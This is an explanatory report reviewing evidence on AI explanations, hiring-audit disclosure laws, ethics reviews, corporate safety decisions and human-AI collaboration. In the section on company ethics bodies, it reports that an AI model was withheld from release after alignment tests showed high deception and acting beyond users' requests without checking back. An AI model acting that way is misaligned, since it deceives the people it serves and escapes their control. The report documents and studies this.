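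Only six of the 51 studies in the review directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used designs meant to stop clinicians accepting advice too readily, such as contrasting explanations. One study where explanations failed to protect clinicians deliberately included wrong AI advice, and clinicians followed it 86% of the time. The only study to test explanations during real-time care showed predictions and heat maps to 45 emergency doctors. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses.

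Meta-analyses have not settled the question either. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that AI assistance improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation, but this was an exploratory comparison between experiments that may also have differed in other ways. An earlier meta-analysis, which Mishra and colleagues describe, found that people did no better with the AI's prediction and an explanation than with the prediction alone.

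### Why explanations help in some studies and not others

One likely reason is that readers can check some explanations but not others. If the explanation for a melanoma diagnosis is that the lesion has black dots at its edge, a dermatologist can look for them. A heat map shows only which parts of the image influenced the diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues point out in their first study that a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted area will assume that the AI used it, when the AI may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same place. The map can therefore seem to confirm a wrong diagnosis.

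Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicted their reliance on the AI better than whether they had an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly found that participants who used the AI's explanations more also said they relied on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on it less. These correlations were small and do not show cause and effect.

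The format of an explanation also matters. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything not on it. A single line of reasoning leaves them free to think of alternatives when a step looks wrong. More detail does not necessarily help. In one study reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer did worse as the explanations became more detailed.

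Studies disagree on whether explanations help experienced clinicians more. In the first skin study, clinicians with more experience of examining lesions under magnification gained slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely did so lost the most accuracy. The second found no link with years of experience. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that juniors gained more. Four junior and four senior clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, which were compared with an expert panel's. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with both the dose and an explanation, although the last improvement could be due to chance. Accuracy improved significantly among the juniors but hardly at all among the seniors.

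He and colleagues then repeated the test on ten cases with nonsense explanations, made by shuffling the reasons at random without telling the clinicians. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, and the juniors were hurt most. Beginners may have the most to gain from good explanations because they make more mistakes, but they are also less able to recognise bad ones. This is plausible, but a test with only eight clinicians is too small to establish it.

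Explanations help people, even experts, only if they spend time on them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict which university students would drop out. They analysed 283 participants, most of whom saw explanations with the AI's advice. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw it did not follow it. They later called this test badly designed because it came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Longer reading was not associated with better answers, perhaps because people spent longer on harder cases.

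Participants took a little over half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. The second skin study tracked dermatologists' eyes and found a similar pattern. When they saw explanations, their eyes stopped on an average of 16.7 points per case if they agreed with the AI and 22.7 if they disagreed. Some systems require people to answer before they see the advice, a form of cognitive forcing designed to make them think harder. But if the AI makes the same mistake as the person, the person has little reason to read the explanation closely.

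## Does public disclosure change what organisations do?

A disclosure about a whole system can reveal bias, which an explanation of one output cannot. But disclosure changes what an organisation does only if customers, regulators or others might react to it. An organisation that expects a reaction may fix a problem before it has to publish, so disclosure can work even when hardly anyone reads it.

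This incentive is stronger when a reaction is more likely. Suppose fixing a biased product would cost a company $200,000, and the company would lose $2 million if customers learned of the bias and left. If there is a 30% chance that someone notices and a 50% chance that customers then leave, the expected loss from doing nothing is $300,000, so the repair is worthwhile. If the chance that someone notices drops to 5%, the expected loss is only $50,000, and it is cheaper to leave the product alone.

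### What New York City's hiring law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is a well-studied attempt to use disclosure against bias. It covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or sorts people applying for a job or a promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department's guide to the law, employers may not use such a tool unless they meet three requirements:

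- The tool has had a bias audit within the past year.
- Information about the audit is public.
- The employer has given applicants or employees certain notices.

The auditor must be independent and report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For software that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, but an employer that interviews only the top 5% of applicants learns little from that count.

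Local Law 144 sets no limit on disparity, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking it, although the figure might help someone sue under other discrimination laws. The law relies on job seekers to avoid employers with bad results, and on employers to buy fairer software in response.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the department's rules, the law applies if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 40% of its decision on the software's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on experience therefore needs an audit. Another employer using the same software would not need one if it gave the interview 40% and the score 30%, and applicants cannot see these weights.

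### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students looked at 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and also wrote to employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had audits and 12 had notices.

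The missing audits suggest widespread disobedience but do not prove it, because an employer without a published audit may use no such software or may have concluded that its software falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell a breach from an exemption, "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and the researchers could not check these claims.

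Employers with bad results have a reason to hide them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for hiding an audit at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit could be used as evidence in it. Suppose an employer sees a 2% chance of the full penalty if it hides an audit, and a 10% chance of losing a $3 million lawsuit if it publishes. The expected cost of hiding the audit is about $11,000, compared with $300,000 for publishing it.

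Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In their experience, many hiring tools, possibly most, broke the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Employers may have held back their worst results, though the researchers could not prove it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that 25 companies had posted audits by September 2024 and that two later took theirs down.

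### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because they knew of no public collection kept by the city. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the low count in the earlier study because each audit contains many ratios. If every audit had 20 ratios, each with an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, about 46% of audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

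Some of the audits revealed little about how the software treated an employer's real applicants. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data if there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores would show roughly equal treatment however biased the software was.

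Missing information about applicants was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. Several audits left out far more people than they counted.

Suppose an audit covers 1,000 White and 200 Black applicants and leaves out another 100 who did not state their race. Of those 100, 60 are Black and 40 are White, and the software selected 12 of the Black applicants and 20 of the White applicants.

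| | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants in the audit | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants in the audit | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| All White applicants | 1,040 | 520 | 50% | 1.00 |
| All Black applicants | 260 | 102 | 39% | 0.78 |

The published ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule, while the true ratio of 0.78 fails it. A reader of the audit cannot know the true ratio but can work out its limits. If x applicants are missing, a group's real selection rate must satisfy:

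selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

In the example, the lowest possible rate for Black applicants is 90/300, or 30%, which would make the ratio 0.6 if the White rate stayed at 50%. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that stated how many applicants were missing, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

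A weak audit can also do harm by reassuring people. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not seem to give the number of applicants in each group.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one breach. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential breaches, though these were not proven.

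The 32 companies were also a poor sample. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the department took them from lists, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had published audits. Its review therefore could not catch an employer that had published nothing.

The department otherwise waited for complaints. It had received none by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service. Applicants who hear nothing back rarely know that software was involved, and if they suspect it, their complaints may not reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring software, 75% of the calls were misdirected. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

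DCWP had earlier told the City Council that it was taking an "education-first approach" and was not an expert in AI. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a company that sells these bias audits, report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The improvements include demonstrations of the software where appropriate and better handling of complaints. But the department declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential breaches the Comptroller had found.

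In 2026 the department gained a more aggressive commissioner, Samuel Levine, and more money. In March, Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the City Council about a $38.9 million settlement with Starbucks under the city's Fair Workweek Law, which regulates work schedules. In May he testified that the budget allowed for 561 staff, the most in the department's history. Both testimonies list the department's recent cases at length, but neither mentions Local Law 144.

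The Starbucks case shows that the department can win large sums from employers. But violations involving hiring software are harder for job applicants to notice than a shift changed at short notice is for a barista.

Stricter enforcement may still come. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's plan for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, named algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. So far the change shows in lawyers' advice, and it is too early to say whether it has made hiring fairer. Wright and colleagues had concluded earlier that null compliance prevents researchers from knowing whether the law reduces or increases discrimination.

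### The face-analysis audits

Disclosure worked much better against biased face-analysis software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. They gave all three the same photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries, and named the companies when they published the results. All three products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

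Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding products from Amazon and Kairos, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table shows error rates for darker-skinned women.

| | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

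The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions, and their error rates had dropped by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos still had error rates similar to those that the other three had started with. The publicity probably caused much of the change, since an industry-wide improvement should have lowered Amazon's and Kairos's error rates too. The evidence is not conclusive, because the first audit had not tested Amazon's or Kairos's products, and their error rates may once have been even higher. The three companies may also have improved their products mainly on photographs like those in the test. A lower error rate at guessing someone's sex also does not show that fewer people were harmed, for instance by a wrongful arrest after a false match.

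The circumstances differed from those in New York in three ways. Outsiders could test the products without the companies' agreement, so no company could declare itself exempt. They tested every product on the same photographs, so customers and journalists could rank the products. The companies that were blamed also controlled the software and could retrain it. Most New York employers rent their hiring software from a vendor, so an employer with a bad audit can complain, switch vendors or stop using the software, but usually cannot fix it.

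### Government registers of algorithms

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms their agencies use. New York City does this in an annual report under Local Law 35. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* describes a 2026 follow-up to a 2023 audit by the State Comptroller. The follow-up found that the city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and started to assess the risks of its tools. But as of April 2026, the city still had no complete inventory, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal way for the public to raise concerns.

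The inventory is incomplete partly because agencies report their own tools. The city's technology office pointed out that its March 2026 report listed a record number of tools. That could mean agencies had become more open, or only that they were using more algorithms. Similarly, if a tool isn't listed, the agency may not use it or may not have reported it.

Someone also has to act on what a register contains. The City Council has ordered an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to be set up by June 2026 to evaluate the risks of agencies' tools and create a complaints process. City Hall later said the budget included six positions for the office, but by late summer had announced nothing further about its work. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) separately requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but the law expires as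 soon as the city delivers the report.

### Scoring AI companies on transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index puts public pressure on the companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere score each company out of 100 on how much it reveals. The average was 37 in 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and rose to 58 in 2024. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports a fall to 40. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training and what happened after they released their models.

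Supporters of disclosure would hope for the rise in the second year, since companies knew that the researchers would score them again. The later fall is harder to interpret because the averages for 2024 and 2025 compare different sets of companies on different criteria. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original criteria, and that edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Adding companies cannot explain why Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31, though the new criteria may explain part of the fall. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not on industry-wide incentives.

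A high transparency score does not mean a model is safe. In 2023 Hugging Face scored 53 for its BLOOMZ model, one point below the top score, but got 0% in the categories for risks and for measures to reduce them. A company could also raise its score by publishing more about a harmful model without changing the model.

### When disclosure has an effect

One clear success cannot prove what makes disclosure work, but the failures suggest the same conditions. The most important is that organisations cannot exempt themselves. Outsiders met this condition for face analysis by testing products directly, which is difficult with hiring software that runs inside an employer's systems. A law could instead require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such software. Failing to file would then itself be a breach, and investigators could check the statements.

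The results also have to be comparable. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcing agency in a standard format, and that the agency keep them all in one public place. Some employers have replaced an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address, and a public archive would prevent them from doing this unnoticed. A standard format would not recover the missing data on race and sex, but it would let readers calculate the same limits for every employer.

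Finally, the information has to reach someone with the power to act on it. Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses are considerably more transparent than the rest. The four in the 2025 edition received, on average, about five times as many points as the other companies for disclosing how they built their models. This may be because business customers can demand information before signing a contract, while people using a free chatbot have little bargaining power. With only four such companies, the difference could also come from their individual policies.

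Job seekers have even less power, because few can turn down an employer over its impact ratio. The department could act for them, but Local Law 144 lets it punish only a missing or defective audit or notice, however large the disparity. If the law set a maximum disparity, the department could also punish employers whose software exceeded it. Those employers would then have a stronger reason to claim that the law does not cover them, so the city would have to close that exemption first.

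## Do ethical principles and reviews change what gets built or released?

Disclosure depends on outsiders to react. Ethics is meant to work earlier, by influencing the people who design and approve a system. It takes three forms. Organisations publish principles, such as "AI should be fair". Professional societies write codes of conduct for individual engineers. Review bodies examine particular projects, and some can hold up funding or stop a release.

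### The case against relying on principles

Published principles for AI look much like those of medical ethics, which have guided doctors for decades. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that they may not work as well for AI, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

- **Common aims and a duty to the person affected.** A doctor must put the patient's interests first. An engineer who builds a loan model works for the bank, not the applicant.
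- **A professional history with settled norms.** Doctors have long experience of what good conduct means in particular situations.
- **Proven methods for turning principles into practice.** Engineers have no tested procedure for getting from a word like "fairness" to a choice of training data.
- **Legal and professional accountability.** A doctor can lose the licence to practise, but an engineer usually needs no licence.

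Mittelstadt adds that agreement on principles can hide deep disagreement. The guidelines in the 2019 survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, converged on five principles (transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy) but often defined them differently. For example, both sides of the COMPAS dispute could have endorsed fairness as a principle, although they wanted conflicting measures of it.

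Defenders of principles accept much of this criticism. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) concedes that critics find principles vague, but proposes using them as a "North Star" for internal audits. Auditors would list the ways a system could violate the company's principles, then check for them before release. Employees can also cite a published principle when objecting to a manager's plan. On this view, principles are useful when somebody has the job of applying them, which is compatible with Mittelstadt's claim that principles alone are not enough.

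### An experiment with a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether a code of ethics changes individuals' decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half of them, chosen at random, were told that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest were told that it was based on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and were shown a short version. Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, mostly based on questions that programmers had posted online, by choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

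The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars run cleanly only when it detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code (43%) were willing to write software that evades tests, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%).

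The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The margin of error on that difference is about 19 percentage points either way, so the code could have deterred one developer in ten from an unethical choice without the researchers detecting it. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what a written code adds to that message. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and others that found no effect.

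A news story may have influenced the students more than the code of ethics did. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the test-evading software, while 12 of the other 44 would. But knowledge of the story was not randomly assigned, and the students who knew it may have been more careful about ethical questions anyway.

The experiment also left out the situation where a code seems most useful, because no participant had to decide whether to refuse a real boss. According to earlier research that McNamara and colleagues cite, one benefit of codes is that they give employees a reason to refuse unethical work.

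### Reviewing research before and after it is done

Ethics boards at American universities mainly protect the people who take part in research. Under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn, so a project on a new algorithm may need no review. Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap, and *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year.

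Researchers who applied to one of the university's main AI funding programmes had to submit a short statement of the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. The programme first chose on merit the proposals it wanted to fund. A panel drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology then read the statements and sent back questions or suggestions. Researchers got no money until they had completed the process. The panel could recommend rejection, but the programme made the final decision.

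In one of the paper's examples, an AI system that helps students stay in education might learn to concentrate on those who are easy to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers could respond by recruiting a collaborator who studies marginalised students and by testing how well the system works for different groups. They can do both easily at the proposal stage.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. All the large ones and 29% of the smaller ones, about 16 in total, went through at least one round of comments. The most common concerns included harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and possible misuse. In a later survey, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Because that share is higher than the share of projects that went through comments, having to write the statement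 may have changed some designs by itself.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. Researchers were judging their own projects, and some may have wanted to please a programme that funds them, although the interviewers came from outside both the panel and the programme. Even when a project changed its design, the finished system may not have harmed fewer people.

Conference reviewers see projects much later, usually after the researchers have collected their data and finished most experiments. At ICLR, a leading AI conference, reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with flags, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They found later public versions of 446 of these and checked whether the concern had been dealt with.

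| Change related to the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors in the last group made changes such as removing personal identifiers, obtaining consent or adding safety tests. But the researchers read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the rejection. One author told the researchers that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers". New reviewers might never raise the same ethical concern, because usually only one of the three to five original reviewers had.

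The 17% figure could overstate the flags' effect, because authors might have made some of the changes anyway. It could also understate the effect, since the study leaves out projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, as well as the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Reviewers had leverage over those papers until the end. The figure can't be compared with Stanford's 58%, which counts researchers who felt some influence rather than changes visible in papers.

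Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before the full paper, while authors can still change the experiments. They also want authors who resubmit a rejected paper to confidentially disclose any ethics concerns flagged earlier, so that those concerns aren't lost.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Dutch authorities had previously used biased algorithms that wrongly caught innocent people in the hunt for benefit fraud. Trouw, a Dutch newspaper, reports that Amsterdam wanted to avoid repeating this when it developed its own model, called Smart Check. City staff screened welfare applications and passed doubtful ones to an investigator, and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, explains that the model was supposed to replicate this first screening. It used information such as income, assets and earlier claims to give each application a risk score, according to the Max Planck Society's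 *Automatically disadvantaged?*

The city took more precautions than most. *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a critical blog post from The Digital Speaker, adds that the city consulted stakeholders and limited the model to 15 criteria it considered non-sensitive. The city also chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. This type is closely related to the later pneumonia model.

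An early version was biased against migrants and men, so the engineers reweighted the training data. Engineers often do this by counting some past cases more than others. Suppose staff had sent 300 of 1,000 applications from migrants for investigation, but only 150 of 1,000 from Dutch nationals. If each investigated application from a migrant counts as 0.75 of a case and each one from a Dutch national counts as 1.5, both groups have 225 investigations. Smaller adjustments to the remaining cases keep each group's total at 1,000, so the model learns from records in which both groups were investigated at the same rate.

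This corrects the old records but does not guarantee equal treatment of new applicants, whose incomes, households and previous claims may follow different patterns. When Amsterdam piloted Smart Check on real applications, the model was biased in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it. The register lists its end date as September 2023.

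Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, ask whether such systems can ever be fair. According to the text republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Paul de Koning, who worked on the project for the city, saw Smart Check as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, thought it threatened claimants' rights in a way that no technical adjustment could fix. The pilot cannot settle this, because one failed model does not prove that every model would fail, and de Zwart's objection would apply even to an accurate one.

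The ethical safeguards did not produce a fair model, but measuring its results on a limited number of real cases gave the city a reason to stop before using it on everyone. Applicants may not be better off, though, because caseworkers still screen the applications. If the early version learned its bias against migrants from caseworkers' past decisions, that bias may continue with nobody measuring it.

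### Company ethics bodies and their power

Google announced an external advisory council on AI in March 2019. It had eight members, who could advise the company but not overrule it. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had reviewed any projects.

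The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer and had some influence. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 most of its members voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones in schools. Nine board members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project. The board could not veto the drones, but its members could embarrass the company by resigning. Each member could do this only once, however, and it left fewer critics inside the company.

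OpenAI used a different kind of check, alignment tests, to examine whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved as its developers intended. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception in the tests and a willingness to go beyond what users asked without checking back.

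The decision shows that a company can stop a major product because of a safety test. The commercial cost was limited, however, because OpenAI still had new products to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, since customers would not want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A model that sold well but harmed people other than its users would be a harder test.

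### Timing, criteria and authority

The reviews differed in when they took place, whether the project could clearly fail, and who could stop it.

| Review | Timing | Measurable test | Who could stop the project | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's panel | Before funding | No | The funding programme | 58% of researchers reported an influence on design |
| ICLR ethics flags | After most of the research | No | The conference could only reject the paper | 17% of resubmissions changed methods or procedures |
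| Axon's board | Before the drones were built | No | Axon's management | Axon went ahead, then paused |
| Amsterdam's pilot | Before full use | Yes, bias between groups | The city | Abandoned |
| OpenAI's alignment tests | Before release | Yes, behaviour in tests | OpenAI | Not released |

The timing of a review matters because changes become harder to make as a project goes on. At Stanford, a researcher could change a plan on paper, whereas an author at ICLR might have to repeat months of experiments and could more easily try another conference.

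A measurable test makes a problem harder to dismiss. Amsterdam's officials could have argued for years about whether Smart Check respected claimants' dignity, but they could not easily defend a model that introduced a new bias and did no better than their staff. However, relying on tests may lead developers to neglect harms that nobody measures, and the kind of concern Axon's board raised would be difficult to score.

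Authority matters most when the other conditions are missing or when stopping is expensive. In both projects that ended, the organisation made the decision without an independent reviewer forcing it to, so these few cases do not show how often an outside body with a veto would succeed. They also do not show the separate effect of each condition, because Amsterdam and OpenAI had all three.

### An ethical limit that a powerful customer rejected

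A company may be unable to control how customers use its product. Anthropic had relaxed its rules for US national security agencies, but still prohibited them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

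In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from defence work. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits.

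Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth made a formal risk determination on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once the Pentagon was running it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than similar AI models. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, saying the Pentagon had "ample support" for the exclusion (Stanciuc,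 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at a hearing in May, the two appeals judges who later formed the majority suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could justify the label. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

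On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court agrees.

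The Pentagon's supporters argue that the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. But the court accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. It objected to the wider penalties, including an order that defence contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

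Anthropic kept its limits and told the appeals court that doing so could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. Keeping them did not necessarily prevent the uses it objected to. Hegseth had told the company in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none had raised such concerns, so the Pentagon could use another company's model instead.

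## When do a person and an AI system together do better than either alone?

Researchers judge human augmentation, in which AI assists people, by two standards. Gain over the unaided person means that people do better with AI than similar people do without it. Synergy means that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. A hospital has a gain without synergy if its doctors make fewer mistakes with AI than without it, but the AI alone would make even fewer.

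### Why synergy is harder to achieve

Suppose an AI system answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 80%. The person cannot tell when the AI is right, so she adopts its answer on a random 70% of cases and uses her own on the rest:

accuracy of the pair = 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%

The pair scores 7 percentage points higher than she does alone, but 3 points lower than the AI alone. Mixing the answers at random always gives a result between the two partners' scores. To beat the AI, she has to choose well when they disagree.

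If their mistakes are unrelated, 100 cases divide up like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 2 |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI would get 98 cases right. Only the person is right in 8 cases, and only the AI is right in 18. To do better than the AI alone, she has to overrule it correctly in more cases than she overrules it wrongly. If she keeps her own answer in 4 of the 8, she can reject the AI's answer in at most 3 of the 18.

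### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published an update covering only generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The update also included experiments that had not tested the AI alone, so many more qualified.

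| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Gain over the unaided person | 0.64 (370 effects) | 0.53 (1,955 effects) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (370 effects) | −0.35 (171 effects) |

The figures are values of Hedges' g, which puts results from different tests on one scale:

g = J × (average score with AI − average score in the comparison) / standard deviation

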